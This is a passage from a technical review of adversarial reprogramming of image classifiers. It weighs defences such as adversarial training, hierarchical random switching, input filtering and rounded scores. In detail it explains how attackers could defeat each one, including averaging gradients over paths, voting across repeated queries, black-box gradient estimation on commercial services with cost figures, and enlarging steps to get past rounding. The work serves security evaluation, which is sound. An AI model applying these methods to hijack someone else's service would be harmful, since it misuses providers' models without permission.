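| Frame | Learned layer | 80.72% → 67.72% | 58.32% → 44.29% | 65.30% → 43.36% |
| Full image | Random | 70.13% → 49.60% | 19.15% → 6.32% | 74.41% → 40.64% |
| Full image | Iterative | 87.98% → 71.65% | 57.63% → 38.07% | 76.03% → 41.80% |
| Full image | Learned layer | 93.84% → 91.96% | 77.28% → 74.06% | 88.70% → 80.62% |

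Adversarial training looks like a good defence against the attacker in the top row. It halves the attacker's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and reduces it on CIFAR-100 to close to the 1% expected from guessing. This attacker uses the same kind of frame and arbitrary mapping as Elsayed and colleagues, who found that adversarial training had no effect. The stronger training, the harder tasks or the different architecture could explain the discrepancy, but nobody has varied them one at a time.

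The same training does very little against the attacker in the bottom row, mostly but not entirely because of the learned layer. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with a frame and a random mapping loses 33 points. Learning the layer reduces the drop to 13 points, using the full image reduces it to 21, and doing both reduces it to 2. On traffic signs, using the full image doesn't help an attacker with a random mapping, who still loses 34 points, but learning the layer as well reduces the drop to 8.

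The pattern mostly holds for other networks and tasks. Zhou and colleagues tabulate 15 combinations of network and task for the full-image attacker with a learned layer, and adversarial training lowers the attacker's accuracy by a median of 3.0 points. The largest fall, from 67.94% to 53.47%, was for a vision transformer reprogrammed to classify photographs of 101 kinds of food. In two cases the robust network was easier to reprogram. With ResNet-18, the attacker's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 86.18% to 87.15%, even though adversarial training had lowered the network's own accuracy on ImageNet by 21 points. The paper doesn't report how much these accuracies vary between runs, so a difference of one point means little.

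Of these tasks, classifying chest X-rays is the closest to something an attacker might want to do. On ResNet-18, the accuracy of the full-image attacker with a learned layer fell from 74.61% to 71.48%, and even that of a framed attacker with an iterative mapping only fell from 70.31% to 66.21%. However, the test set has only 624 images, and one common diagnosis could be inflating all of these figures.

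### What other studies of robust models found

Studies of visual prompting, which adapts a frozen image model by learning a change to its input, provide more evidence. *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models* (2022) treats adversarial reprogramming as one form of this technique, so experiments with visual prompts on robust models also test reprogramming.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Visual Prompting*, tested four adversarially trained ImageNet networks on eight tasks. With a random mapping, accuracy on traffic signs fell from 47.14% on the ordinary ResNet-18 to 12.42% on the robust one. With an iterative mapping, it fell from 52.86% to 17.47%. These results agree well with the top half of the table above.

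The programs for ordinary networks looked like noise, while those for robust networks contained recognisable shapes and textures. Li and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that the input gradients of robust networks follow features people can see. A program that has to use such features probably has fewer ways to control the network's output, which would help explain why the weaker attacks do so much worse on robust networks.

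Li and colleagues then tried to recover the lost accuracy by merging the 1,000 outputs into fewer groups, representing each group by its highest score, and matching groups to answers. On traffic signs, this raised the robust ResNet-18's accuracy from 17.47% to 20.24%. The largest gains with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 were on pet breeds, at between six and seven percentage points. Regrouping the outputs changes the mapping much less than learning a weight for each output, and they didn't test a learned layer. Their results therefore confirm that adversarial training hampers attackers who use one-to-one mappings, but only Zhou and colleagues' results support the finding that it hardly hampers a stronger attacker.

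Choosing a more robust model doesn't necessarily give an owner more protection either. Li and colleagues saw no clear relationship between the performance gaps among robust networks on ImageNet and the gaps after prompting. *Towards Robust and Accurate Visual Prompting* (2023) reaches the same main conclusions and proposes the same remedy under nearly the same name. It appears to be an earlier version of the work, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

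### Does the output layer do the attacker's work?

The experiments with a learned layer may barely test whether adversarial training stops a program. An ImageNet network already responds differently to ships and frogs, so a layer that can weigh all 1,000 scores may be able to tell the two classes apart without a program.

The 2026 theory by Ye and colleagues distinguishes lost information from a restricted label mapping, and this distinction also applies to linear layers over the scores. A random mapping is severely restrictive because the program must push every ship image towards one arbitrary category. A learned layer relaxes this restriction, so adversarial training can stop the attacker only by removing information from the outputs.

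Their experiment on classifying rotated digits as odd or even also shows how freedom at the input and freedom at the output can depend on each other. The simpler of their two networks had an error rate of 39.8% with free choice of labels but no rotation of the input, 36.1% with rotation but a restricted set of label mappings, and 1.0% with both freedoms. These networks had no adversarial training, but the pattern resembles the table for XCiT-S12, where attackers did best by improving both the program and the mapping.

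Li, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Reprogram Once*, measured how much an output layer can do without a learned program. They passed the attacker's labelled images through an ordinary ResNet-18 once and recorded the scores z. From these they computed the average score vector μ for each answer, the share π of images with that answer, and a matrix Σ describing how the scores vary within an answer. A new image gets the answer with the highest value of

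zᵀΣ⁻¹μ − ½μᵀΣ⁻¹μ + log π

Only the first term depends on the image, and it is a weighted sum of the scores, so this is a linear layer of the same form as the learned one. Computing it requires only the full list of scores for each image, not gradients. They also tested whether learning a program for up to 20 further passes through the data improved the result. The next table shows their figures for full-size images alongside the effect of adversarial training on ResNet-18 in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

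| Attacker's task | Output layer alone | Layer and learned program | Effect of adversarial training on the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.9% | 86.9% | +1.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.8% | 64.8% | −0.6 points |
| Traffic signs | 75.9% | 84.5% | −11.0 points |

So the objection is largely right for the two CIFAR tasks, where the output layer accounts for nearly all the accuracy and the program contributes little for adversarial training to disrupt. The program contributes more on traffic signs, which look less like ImageNet photographs, and adversarial training hurts reprogramming more there. The program matters even more for street-view house numbers, where it raised accuracy from 60.6% to 84.7%. Zhou and colleagues don't report results for house numbers, but a robust network might resist reprogramming relatively well on such a task.

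The results on food photographs don't fit this explanation. In the 2026 study, a learned program added nothing to the output layer's 52.8%, yet both robust networks that Zhou and colleagues tested on food lost accuracy, one by 7 points and the other by 14. Perhaps robust networks' scores contain less of the detail that distinguishes one dish from another. The comparison is loose, though, because the two groups fitted their layers differently and the food results come from different architectures. Neither group fitted an output layer alone to a robust network. That experiment would take little compute and would show how much accuracy an attacker can get from such a network without a program.

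For an owner, the objection changes the explanation more than the outcome, because an attacker can sell a reprogrammed network's correct answers whether they come from the frame or the layer. Elsayed and colleagues allow the attacker to use any consistent conversion of the outputs, and the target model still does almost all of the computing when the attacker adds a layer of 10,010 numbers. Learning a good layer can also be much quicker than learning a program. On a flower-recognition task with CLIP, a model that compares images with text, *You Only Reprogram Once* reports 94.0% accuracy after 17 seconds of fitting, while the methods that learned a program took between 45 minutes and two hours and were less accurate.

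Adversarial training may even help the attacker. When Zhou and colleagues applied small perturbations to the traffic signs, the ordinary XCiT-S12 with a full-image program and a learned layer classified only 1.74% of them correctly, while the robust version classified 20.85% correctly. The attacker would lose 8 points of accuracy on unperturbed signs but have a classifier that is harder for others to fool.

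## Do networks with random parts stop reprogramming?

A stochastic defence, unlike adversarial training, makes the network compute slightly differently on every query, so the attacker needs one program that works on many versions of the network. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proposed such a defence and presented it as the first defence against adversarial reprogramming.

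The idea of using random parts came from two small experiments on misclassification attacks. Changing an image in a random direction very rarely made a network misclassify it, and networks with the same architecture but different starting weights had different weak spots. An attacker facing a constantly changing network would therefore need a weakness that all its versions share.

### Three ways of disturbing a network

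Wang and colleagues compared their defence with three older ones. Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) randomly sets some of a layer's outputs to zero and mostly spares the large ones. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, give the formula. If a layer produces the values h₁, …, hₘ, SAP makes r random draws, with replacement, in which value j comes up with probability

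pⱼ = |hⱼ| / (|h₁| + … + |hₘ|)

SAP keeps every value that is drawn at least once in r draws, which has probability qⱼ = 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ, and sets the rest to zero. It divides each value it keeps by qⱼ so that the average over many queries still equals hⱼ. For example, if a layer outputs 6, 3 and 1 and SAP makes three draws, it keeps the 6 with probability 94%, the 3 with probability 66% and the 1 with probability 27%. When SAP keeps the 1, the next layer receives 3.7.

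Dropout also sets random values to zero, but with the same probability for large and small ones. Programmers normally use it only during training, to prevent overfitting. Defensive dropout keeps it on when the network is in use. The third defence adds Gaussian noise, random numbers drawn from a bell curve, to the input of every convolutional layer during training and use.

All three defences start from an ordinary network and disturb it. The disturbance also affects legitimate queries, so a stronger defence reduces clean accuracy more. The attacker can also conveniently target the undisturbed network, because it resembles all the disturbed versions.

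### How hierarchical random switching works

Hierarchical random switching (HRS) avoids a central network. The owner cuts the network into consecutive blocks and makes several versions of each, called channels, which have the same structure but different weights. For every query, a random switcher picks one channel in each block. The chosen channels form a path, which is a complete network of the original size.

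The default set-up on the project's code page (Wang 2019, *Hierarchical Random Switching*) divides the network into two blocks. The first contains all the convolutional layers and the first fully connected layer, and the second contains the other fully connected layer and the output layer. Each block has 30 channels, giving 30 × 30 = 900 paths, so two successive queries have a 1 in 900 chance of taking the same path.

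The owner has to store 30 copies of each block, and so 30 times the original number of weights. For ResNet 50, which has about 25 million weights, that would be about 750 million. Storing 900 separate networks would take 900 times the original number. Cutting the same network into three blocks with 30 channels each would give 27,000 paths without more storage. The computation per query hardly changes, because each query still passes through one network of the original size.

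Every path has to work, although nobody trains all 900 individually. Wang and colleagues train the blocks in order:

1. They train 30 complete networks independently, from different random starting weights.
2. They keep the first block of each network, freeze its weights and discard the rest.
3. They train 30 second blocks on top, while the switcher keeps changing the first block underneath. Each second block thereby learns to work with all 30 first blocks.

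This takes 60 training runs, and the number of runs grows with the number of channels rather than the number of paths. On CIFAR-10, HRS reduced clean accuracy by at most 0.48 percentage points.

### The reprogramming test

The target model was a small CIFAR-10 classifier, which the attacker wanted to use to read MNIST digits. The classifier takes 32 × 32 pixel images, so a 28 × 28 digit would leave room for a frame only two pixels wide. Wang and colleagues therefore gave the attacker a different kind of program, a locally connected layer, which computes each value of the new image as a weighted sum of a small patch of the digit, with separate weights for every position. If the layer turns a grey digit directly into all 3,072 values of a colour image and adds a constant to each, the attacker learns 15,360 numbers with 2 × 2 patches and 30,720 with 3 × 3 patches.

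Such a layer is more powerful than a frame, because it works even on a purely linear model. It replaces the digit x̃ with Ax̃ + b, where A holds the weights of the patches and b the constants. A linear model with weights v then computes

vᵀ(Ax̃ + b) = (Aᵀv)ᵀx̃ + vᵀb

The attacker can choose A to change how much each pixel of the digit counts. The output side of the attack was much weaker, since it assigned each digit one fixed CIFAR-10 category, as in the 2018 attack. This kind of mapping did far worse against adversarial training than a learned output layer did.

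The attacker had white-box access. On the unprotected network, reprogramming accuracy reached 90.53% with 2 × 2 patches and 95.07% with 3 × 3 patches. Wang and colleagues then attacked the protected networks for 50 passes through the training data. They report that HRS reduced reprogramming accuracy significantly and that the other defences had less effect.

The paper plots these results as curves but gives no final accuracies for the protected networks. The code page has a script for the attack but no results. Readers can therefore rank the defences but can't tell how much accuracy the attacker lost. A provider would view a drop from 95% to 80% very differently from a drop to 20%.

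It is also unclear whether the reprogramming test included adversarial training. Wang and colleagues say they used the same set of defences as in their misclassification experiments, which contains SAP, dropout at three rates, Gaussian noise, and HRS with 10, 20 and 30 channels per block. They also used adversarial training in some of those experiments, but don't name it when describing the reprogramming test. We therefore can't tell from this test whether HRS or adversarial training is better against reprogramming.

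The comparison with SAP and dropout may also overstate HRS's advantage. HRS randomises the whole network, but Wang and colleagues applied SAP and dropout at only one point, between the two fully connected layers. They made their main comparison fairer by tuning the defences to similar clean accuracy, but SAP might have performed differently if applied after every nonlinear layer, as in its original version.

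No later study appears to have retested HRS against reprogramming. When Zheng and colleagues reviewed the field in 2022, HRS was the only earlier defence against reprogramming they knew of.

### An attacker with the weights can remove the switcher

Zheng and colleagues object that white-box access is unrealistic. A further problem is that HRS can't protect a model its owner has published, because anyone who downloads all the weights can run the network without the switcher. Any single path is an ordinary network with no protection, and it is almost as accurate on the original task as a network built without HRS. An attacker could pick one path and reprogram it, presumably about as easily as a network built without HRS.

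The experiment covers a rarer situation, in which the attacker knows the weights but has to send the images through the provider's own switching network. This could happen if the weights leaked, or if a provider published a model and also ran a free service with it. The attacker would then learn the program on their own computers and run it on the provider's.

### Averaging over the randomness

The standard adaptive attack on a stochastic defence is called expectation over transformation (EOT). It became widely known through Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. On a stochastic network, the input gradient depends on the random choices made for that query, so following the gradient of one query can lead the attacker astray. EOT follows the average instead. If fₜ is the version of the network that results from the random choice t, then

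gradient of the average loss ≈ (1/k) × (sum of the gradients of loss(fₜ(x), y) over k random draws of t)

Suppose the network has two equally likely versions. At one pixel, the gradient is +3 in the first and −1 in the second, so the average is +1. An attacker who uses one draw gets the right sign half the time. Averaging ten draws gives the right sign 95% of the time but takes ten times as much computation.

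Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on obscuring the gradients an attacker uses, through randomness or other means. One of these resized each image at random and padded it with zeros before classification. Its inventors had considered an attack over many random choices "computationally impossible", and their own strongest attack left the network with 32.8% accuracy. Such an attack, EOT, reduced this to 0.0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

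Athalye and colleagues attacked SAP by averaging ten gradients per step and reported 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Two years later, Dhillon, an inventor of SAP, and Carlini, one of the attackers, found that the attack had used a weakened copy of the defence. SAP is supposed to average its output over many passes, but the copy did not. Carlini had also doubled the number of draws to restore clean accuracy, so fewer values dropped out. Against the correct version, the attack succeeded less than half the time, even with over 10,000 steps.

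Dhillon and Carlini then noticed that adversarial images made for the unprotected network fooled SAP 70% of the time. They built a new attack that ran each image through SAP but computed the gradient as if SAP were absent. This cut accuracy to 0.1%, almost the same result as in 2018. SAP had survived its first adaptive attack before falling to this one, so a defence that withstands one adaptive attack may still be weak.

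### How HRS withstood adaptive misclassification attacks

Wang and colleagues tested HRS against both kinds of attack. For EOT, they averaged ten gradients and found no significant gain from averaging more. In their fixed-randomness attack, the attacker switches the randomness off, prepares the adversarial image on the resulting fixed network, and then submits it to the stochastic network. The fixed network is the undisturbed network for SAP, dropout and noise, and a single path for HRS.

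The main attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), a multi-step method also used in most adversarial training. With pixel changes of up to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, PGD fooled HRS 51.1% of the time on CIFAR-10, and a variant with a different loss fooled it 54.5% of the time. Both attacks fooled all the other stochastic defences 100% of the time. EOT raised success rates only slightly. The fixed-randomness attack fooled HRS less often than ordinary PGD did, which suggests that one path represents the others poorly.

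Wang and colleagues also measured how much the input gradient varied between queries. In the next table, the defence rate is the share of PGD attacks that failed, averaged over several attack strengths.

| Network | Standard deviation of the input gradient | Mean defence rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 0 | 29.2% |
| SAP | 0.03 | 29.4% |
| Dropout, rate 0.3 | 0.23 | 29.6% |
| Dropout, rate 0.7 | 0.52 | 32.6% |
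| Gaussian noise | 0.64 | 39.9% |
| HRS, 10 × 10 channels | 0.74 | 61.0% |
| HRS, 30 × 30 channels | 0.80 | 69.7% |

More variable gradients go with better protection, but unevenly. Raising the standard deviation from 0 to 0.52 gains about three points, while raising it from 0.64 to 0.74 gains 21. The shape of the gradients' distribution probably matters too. Wang and colleagues show an example for one input value in which the gradients of the older defences cluster around a single peak, but those of HRS do so less clearly. The average resembles a typical gradient when there is one peak, but with several it may fall between them and fit no path particularly well.

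That would help HRS if no good attack exists, but it could also mean that EOT is the wrong attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) found this problem in defences that pick one of several complete networks for each query. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, they proved that an attack using averaged gradients can fail to find a successful change even when one exists.

An attack that follows the average gradient can fail against a random ensemble even when a better attack exists. Suppose the ensemble picks with equal probability between two linear classifiers, whose scores are 1 − δ₁ and 1 − δ₂, where δ₁ and δ₂ are the attacker's changes to two pixels. A classifier errs when its score falls below zero, and the attacker's total change, √(δ₁² + δ₂²), may be at most 1.2. The average gradient is the same size for both pixels, so the attack changes them equally and ends at δ₁ = δ₂ ≈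 0.85. Both scores are then about 0.15, and neither classifier errs. Changing only the first pixel, by 1.2, lowers the first score to −0.2 and fools the ensemble half the time.

Their own attack, ARC, goes through the networks one at a time. At each step it looks for a change that fools the current network, combines it with the changes found so far, and keeps the result unless the ensemble's average accuracy goes up. They tried it on pairs of CIFAR-10 networks trained by a method that had seemed to make them about 15 points more accurate under attack than a single adversarially trained network. Under ARC, the pairs were less accurate than the single network on five architectures.

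HRS also picks one of many networks at random, and Wang and colleagues tested it with averaged gradients. Misclassification attacks could therefore succeed against it more often than the reported 51.1%. However, Dbouk and Shanbhag studied a different kind of ensemble. HRS has hundreds of paths that share blocks, so ARC would have to handle many more than two networks.

### A learned program already averages over paths

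The reprogramming test includes no separate run with EOT or fixed randomness. The code page lists EOT as an option for misclassification attacks but not for reprogramming. This would be a serious gap in a study of misclassification, but it matters less here.

A misclassification attack typically takes about a hundred steps on one image. An attacker learning a program takes thousands of steps, each on a new batch of images, while the switcher keeps changing the path. Suppose each batch contains 128 of the 60,000 MNIST training digits and goes through one path. Fifty passes through the data then give about 23,000 steps, or 26 for each of the 900 paths and about 780 for each first-block channel. The attacker therefore minimises the average loss over all paths without doing anything special. In effect this is EOT with one path drawn per step, averaged across steps.

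This makes the result somewhat more convincing. If reprogramming accuracy stays low after so much averaging, different paths may really need different programs, or in Zheng and colleagues' terms, their gradients may be poorly aligned.

But the attacker may also have stopped training too early. Noisy gradients slow learning, and Elsayed and colleagues trained for 60,000 steps for MNIST on ordinary networks. An attacker who knew about HRS could train for longer, or average the gradients of several paths at each step.

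An attacker who has the weights could even compute the average over all 900 paths exactly. With the default split, each image passes through the 30 first blocks, and each of the 30 results passes through the 30 second blocks. The convolutional layers usually take up most of the computation in such a network, so the total would be closer to 30 ordinary passes than to 900. Anyone with a graphics card could easily do this on a network this small.

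The attacker doesn't need a program that works on every path, either. By analogy with ARC, the attacker could target only half of the first-block channels. The program would then work on about half the queries, and repeating each query several times could make up for the failures.

### Asking the same question many times

Using unreliable answers to stop reprogramming assumes that the attacker submits each image only once. A stochastic network can give a different answer each time, so the attacker can submit the same image repeatedly and take the most common answer.

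Suppose the attacker's task has two possible answers, and the reprogrammed network is right 65% of the time. If each answer is independent, a majority vote over 25 answers raises accuracy to about 94%. If all paths fail on the same images, voting doesn't change accuracy. The table also shows an intermediate case, in which 75% of paths are right on three fifths of the images and half are right on the rest.

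| Queries per image | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Same errors on every path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 5 | 76% | 74% | 65% |
| 9 | 83% | 77% | 65% |
| 25 | 94% | 80% | 65% |

The paths through an HRS network probably make some of the same errors, because many paths have a block in common and all were trained on the same photographs. Nobody has measured how much voting would help a reprogrammed HRS network.

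Voting helps most with the half-working program described above. If a digit-reading program gives the right answer on half the paths and a random digit on the others, it is right on 55% of single queries. Over 25 queries, the right digit gets about 14 votes and each wrong digit gets about one, so the vote is almost always correct. The vote would fail more often if the other paths all returned the same wrong digit.

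At the price Tsai and colleagues paid Clarifai, 25 queries cost about 2.4 cents. That is far too expensive for reading digits, but may be reasonable for more valuable tasks such as classifying medical images.

Repeated queries have already helped attackers against other randomised classifiers. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) describes an attacker who probes a classifier that separates malicious from legitimate samples. The classifier sometimes answers at random, which misleads an attacker who trusts every answer. Submitting each probe several times and discarding the probes that got inconsistent answers raised the attack's success rate by 16.7%.

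An attacker who wants a misclassification doesn't need to take a vote over repeated queries, because one wrong answer is enough. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this advantage the "Nag Factor". If a stochastic classifier labels an adversarial image correctly with probability p, it does so N times in a row with probability pᴺ. At p = 0.9, the chance of 20 correct labels in a row is only 12%.

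A network with random parts can give different answers to the same input, but reprogramming attackers usually can't exploit this because they don't know which answer is right. In some tasks they can find out. An attacker who submits a CAPTCHA solution to a website learns at once whether it was correct, so a program that succeeds 30% of the time needs about 3.3 attempts on average.

The provider could respond by choosing the path based on the image, so that the same image always takes the same path. Voting over identical queries would then be useless. But the attacker could change one unimportant pixel by a single step and get a new path, unless the provider's rule ignored such small differences.

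### Is the randomness doing the work?

Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness where possible. They took three stochastic defences against misclassification and made them deterministic by using the same random numbers for every query. Two of them still resisted a white-box attack about as well as before. One was randomised smoothing, which adds noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote, and the other used an energy-based model to clean up noisy images.

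The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to restore noisy pictures. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed pattern and 83% when it alternated between two patterns. Lucas and colleagues rightly emphasise that most of the protection remains without randomness, but the 21-point loss with one fixed pattern is hard to reconcile with their general claim that making a defence deterministic doesn't reduce its robustness.

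They didn't test HRS, and their argument applies to it differently. The other defences contain something besides randomness that can help, such as a majority vote or a cleaning step. If the owner of an HRS network fixes the random choice, only one ordinary, unprotected path remains. HRS's protection therefore has to come from switching between paths or from the differences between them.

Researchers continued to propose stochastic defences. In *Non-Determinism in Neural Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Khan, Sha and colleagues, 2019), the network draws each weight from a bell curve with a learned centre and width. Training tends to shrink the widths, which weakens the defence, so Khan and colleagues set a minimum width and raise it gradually. One of their two white-box attacks takes only a single step along the gradient, the same kind of test that Athalye and colleagues had criticised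 in the evaluation of SAP. *Adversarial Robustness through Random Weight Sampling* (Ma, Dong and Xu) also randomises the weights.

The most relevant design for reprogramming may be *AdvMS* (2020), which switches at random between adversarially trained models. *AdvMS* argues that strengthening a single defence brings diminishing returns while its drawbacks keep growing. Each path in an AdvMS network would have some protection of its own, unlike a path in HRS. However, adversarial training barely hindered attackers with a learned output layer, and random switching might not hinder them much either if they averaged the scores from several queries.

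### Black-box attackers may have more trouble

Randomness is most likely to stop reprogramming by customers who can only send queries, but there is no published test of HRS against reprogramming by such customers. Despite their criticism, Lucas and colleagues cite earlier work in which randomness improved resistance to black-box misclassification attacks.

Random switching in an HRS network adds noise to a black-box attacker's gradient estimates. In the method Tsai and colleagues used, the attacker changes the input by a small amount μ in a random direction, queries the network with both versions, and compares the losses. On a fixed network, any difference in loss comes from the change to the input, but on an HRS network the two queries almost always take different paths, so the switching also contributes to the difference.

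This noise can be much larger than the signal. For a program with 3,072 adjustable values, a gradient of length 1 and μ = 0.1, a step in a random direction typically changes the loss by 0.1/√3072, or about 0.002. If the loss has a standard deviation of 0.1 across paths, the noise in the difference is about 0.14, nearly 80 times the signal. Averaging it away would take about 6,000 (nearly 80²) times as many queries as on a fixed network.

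These numbers are only an illustration, because no one has measured how much the loss varies between paths when an attacker reprograms HRS. The attacker could also take larger steps, since reprogramming doesn't require small changes. With μ = 1, the factor falls to about 60. The comparison would then describe the slope less accurately but might still be good enough to learn a program.

An attacker who fits only an output layer avoids the problem, because that attack needs scores but no gradients. The switching would still make the scores noisier, but the attacker could average them over a few queries per image. How well this works depends on how similar the scores from different paths are. In HRS, each of the second blocks learned to give the right CIFAR-10 answer with any of the first blocks. The scores should therefore agree fairly well on photographs like those in CIFAR-10, and perhaps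 much less on the attacker's images.

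## Does filtering inputs or returning less detailed outputs stop it?

A provider can also screen the images customers send or return less detailed outputs, neither of which requires retraining the network. Few studies have tested either measure directly against reprogramming, so much of the case for or against them has to be inferred from how the attack works.

### Programs that are hard to see

When the original attack is used for MNIST, its frame fills over 99% of the picture with coloured noise. A filter for such borders would be easy to write, but attackers don't need a conspicuous border. Elsayed and colleagues also reprogrammed Inception V3 to read digits with a very small program, and with one that was nearly invisible because it changed each pixel by only a small percentage of its range.

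They then hid the whole task inside an ordinary ImageNet photograph. They scrambled the digit's pixels in a fixed order, combined them with the program, shrank the result and added it to the photograph:

X_adv = clip(photograph + α tanh(S + W ⊙ M′))

S is the scrambled digit on its canvas, M′ is the mask scrambled in the same order, and α is a small number that keeps the change faint. The clip function moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest limit. The images looked very much like the photograph, and the network still recognised the digits.

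Elsayed and colleagues describe accuracy as "lower" with the small program and the hidden one, but don't discuss how much lower. For the nearly invisible program, they say only that the attack still succeeded. A filter that forces attackers to hide their programs may therefore make the attack less accurate. It could also make other defences more useful, since compression might erase a faint program more easily than a bold one, but Elsayed and colleagues didn't test that.

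### Cropping, compressing and rejecting images

Cropping removes the outer part of the frame that holds the adversarial program. Keeping only the central 224 × 224 pixels of a 299 × 299 image removes 44% of the picture, but an attacker with a 28 × 28 digit still has 49,392 pixels for the program, far more than in the small frames that still worked for Zheng and colleagues. An attacker who spreads the program over the whole image loses even less. Cropping also removes the edges of honest customers' photographs.

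More generally, a fixed filter becomes part of the system being attacked. If the provider applies a filter T before the network f, customers query f(T(x)), and a black-box attacker learns a program for that combination without knowing T. The filter only helps if it removes something that every good program needs. A random filter makes learning noisier, but attackers can average over the randomness, as Athalye and colleagues did when they used a misclassification attack to break random resizing and padding.

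Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, nevertheless state that cleaning up inputs before classification (input sanitisation) disrupts reprogramming. They give no experiment or citation for this claim, which they make in passing to distinguish reprogramming from their own attack. Their tests of that attack suggest the opposite.

Cerreta and Costa used a genetic search to make a commercial-grade detector of unsafe images sort faces by ethnicity, age or gender. The search starts with 32 random masks that brighten, recolour, compress or distort regions of an image, keeps those that work best, and combines and mutates them over hundreds of generations. The best masks reached 86% on ethnicity but only about 65% on the other two tasks. Cerreta and Costa treat this as a separate kind of attack from reprogramming, but both use one learned change for every image and a rule for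 interpreting the outputs.

They then altered the masked images before the detector received them. On the gender task, accuracy was 69.6% without alterations. It fell to 67.5% when they shifted the face by a few pixels and to 69.3% when they changed the brightness, while blurring (69.8%) and JPEG compression (69.7%) made no real difference. The largest fall on any task was 2.1 points, even though the search for the masks had not included these alterations.

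This is the closest available test of filtering, but it may overstate how well other programs would survive it. The masks change large regions by similar amounts, while the original attack learns a value for every pixel and may rely on fine detail that compression destroys. Cerreta and Costa also used only mild, fixed alterations. They did not test stronger, randomised ones, which would also blur the details that honest customers want the model to recognise.

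The provider could instead reject images that don't resemble the training data. This should catch the crude frame more easily than a program hidden in a photograph. But most of the rejections could be false alarms. Suppose one query in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and the filter catches all of these but also rejects 1% of honest images. Out of a million queries, it would reject 100 from attackers and 9,999 from honest customers. A content-moderation service can hardly use such a filter, because it has to judge whatever people upload.

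### Learning a program from scores alone

The detail of the outputs matters because a black-box attacker has to learn from them. Tsai and colleagues assumed that the service returns a confidence score for every category. They assigned several categories to each label in their own task where possible and averaged the scores, so they could compute a loss for any program they tried.

To find out how to improve the program, they changed it slightly in q random directions and measured the loss each time. With W for the program's adjustable numbers, L for the loss and d for the number of adjustable numbers, the estimated gradient is

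ĝ = (d/q) × sum over j = 1, …, q of [(L(W + μuⱼ) − L(W))/μ] × uⱼ

Each uⱼ is a random direction of length 1, and μ is the step size. The fraction in square brackets is the slope of the loss in that direction. Suppose there are two adjustable numbers and the true gradient is (3, −1). If the two directions happen to be (1, 0) and (0, 1), the slopes are 3 and −1, and the formula returns (3, −1) exactly. The factor d compensates for the small share of the gradient that one random direction captures.

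Each image costs q + 1 queries per step, one for the current program and q for its altered versions. Tsai and colleagues used batches of 20 images, so with q = 25 one step took 520 queries. These are their results on commercial services:

| Original task → attacker's task | q | Queries | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai nudity filter → autism | 15 | 12,800 | $14.24 | 64.04% |
| Clarifai nudity filter → autism | 25 | 24,000 | $23.20 | 65.70% |
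| Clarifai moderation → autism | 15 | 11,900 | $13.52 | 65.14% |
| Clarifai moderation → autism | 25 | 23,800 | $23.04 | 67.32% |
| Clarifai moderation → diabetic eye disease | 15 | 15,200 | $18.24 | 71.03% |
| Clarifai moderation → diabetic eye disease | 25 | 26,400 | $31.68 | 72.75% |
| Microsoft traffic signs → autism | 1 | 1,860 | $3.72 | 48.15% |
| Microsoft traffic signs → autism | 5 | 5,580 | $11.16 | 62.34% |
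| Microsoft traffic signs → autism | 10 | 10,230 | $20.46 | 67.80% |

The query counts for Microsoft match a single pass through the 930 training scans. The attack also works with very poor gradient estimates. A 200 × 200 scan in a 299 × 299 image leaves 148,203 numbers to adjust, and each estimate uses only 25 random directions. It typically points about 89 degrees away from the true gradient, and at 90 degrees it would be useless. Learning still works because the steps go slightly downhill on average and their errors partly cancel.

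These results probably understate what an attacker could do, because Tsai and colleagues saved queries on the commercial services by matching the model's categories to the new task's answers at random. On ResNet 50, matching them by how often the model already returned each category raised accuracy by roughly 3 to 5 points.

### Rounded scores

Returning fewer categories doesn't remove the signal the attack uses. The nudity filter returns only two scores, and because they add up to 1, they amount to one number per image. That was enough for 65.70% accuracy on the autism task. Rounding that number is a more promising restriction, because the estimator relies on small differences in it.

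Tsai and colleagues didn't test rounding, but its effect can be roughly estimated from the formula. If the score's gradient has length 1 and there are 148,203 numbers to adjust, a step of size μ in a random direction typically changes the score by μ/385. At their setting of μ = 0.01, that is 0.000026, so rounding to two decimal places would hide the change about 99.7% of the time.

The attacker can respond by taking larger steps. At μ = 10, the score changes by about 0.026, which is large enough to show after rounding. The step is spread over so many pixel values that each one also moves by only about 0.026, or roughly three of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file. A larger step would make the slope estimate less precise, and nobody knows how much that would reduce accuracy. Rounding to two decimals probably delays an attacker who uses the published settings more than one who adapts them.

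Most customers would hardly notice the missing decimals. Those who combine scores from several models or set very strict thresholds might.

Cerreta and Costa suggest calibration instead, which adjusts scores so that a confidence of 80% is right about 80% of the time. They didn't test it and call the argument only suggestive. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs z by a constant T before converting them to probabilities, so

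log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = (zᵢ − zⱼ)/T

Temperature scaling with T = 2 turns odds of 9 to 1 into 3 to 1, and the attacker can square the new odds to recover the original ones. This calibration makes the scores more useful to honest customers, but it doesn't hide any information from attackers unless the scores are also rounded.

### Returning only the top label

A service that returns only its top label is harder to exploit. Small changes to the adversarial program rarely change the label, so most of the output differences used to estimate the gradient would be zero. Tsai and colleagues cite misclassification attacks that work with labels alone, but all their experiments use scores.

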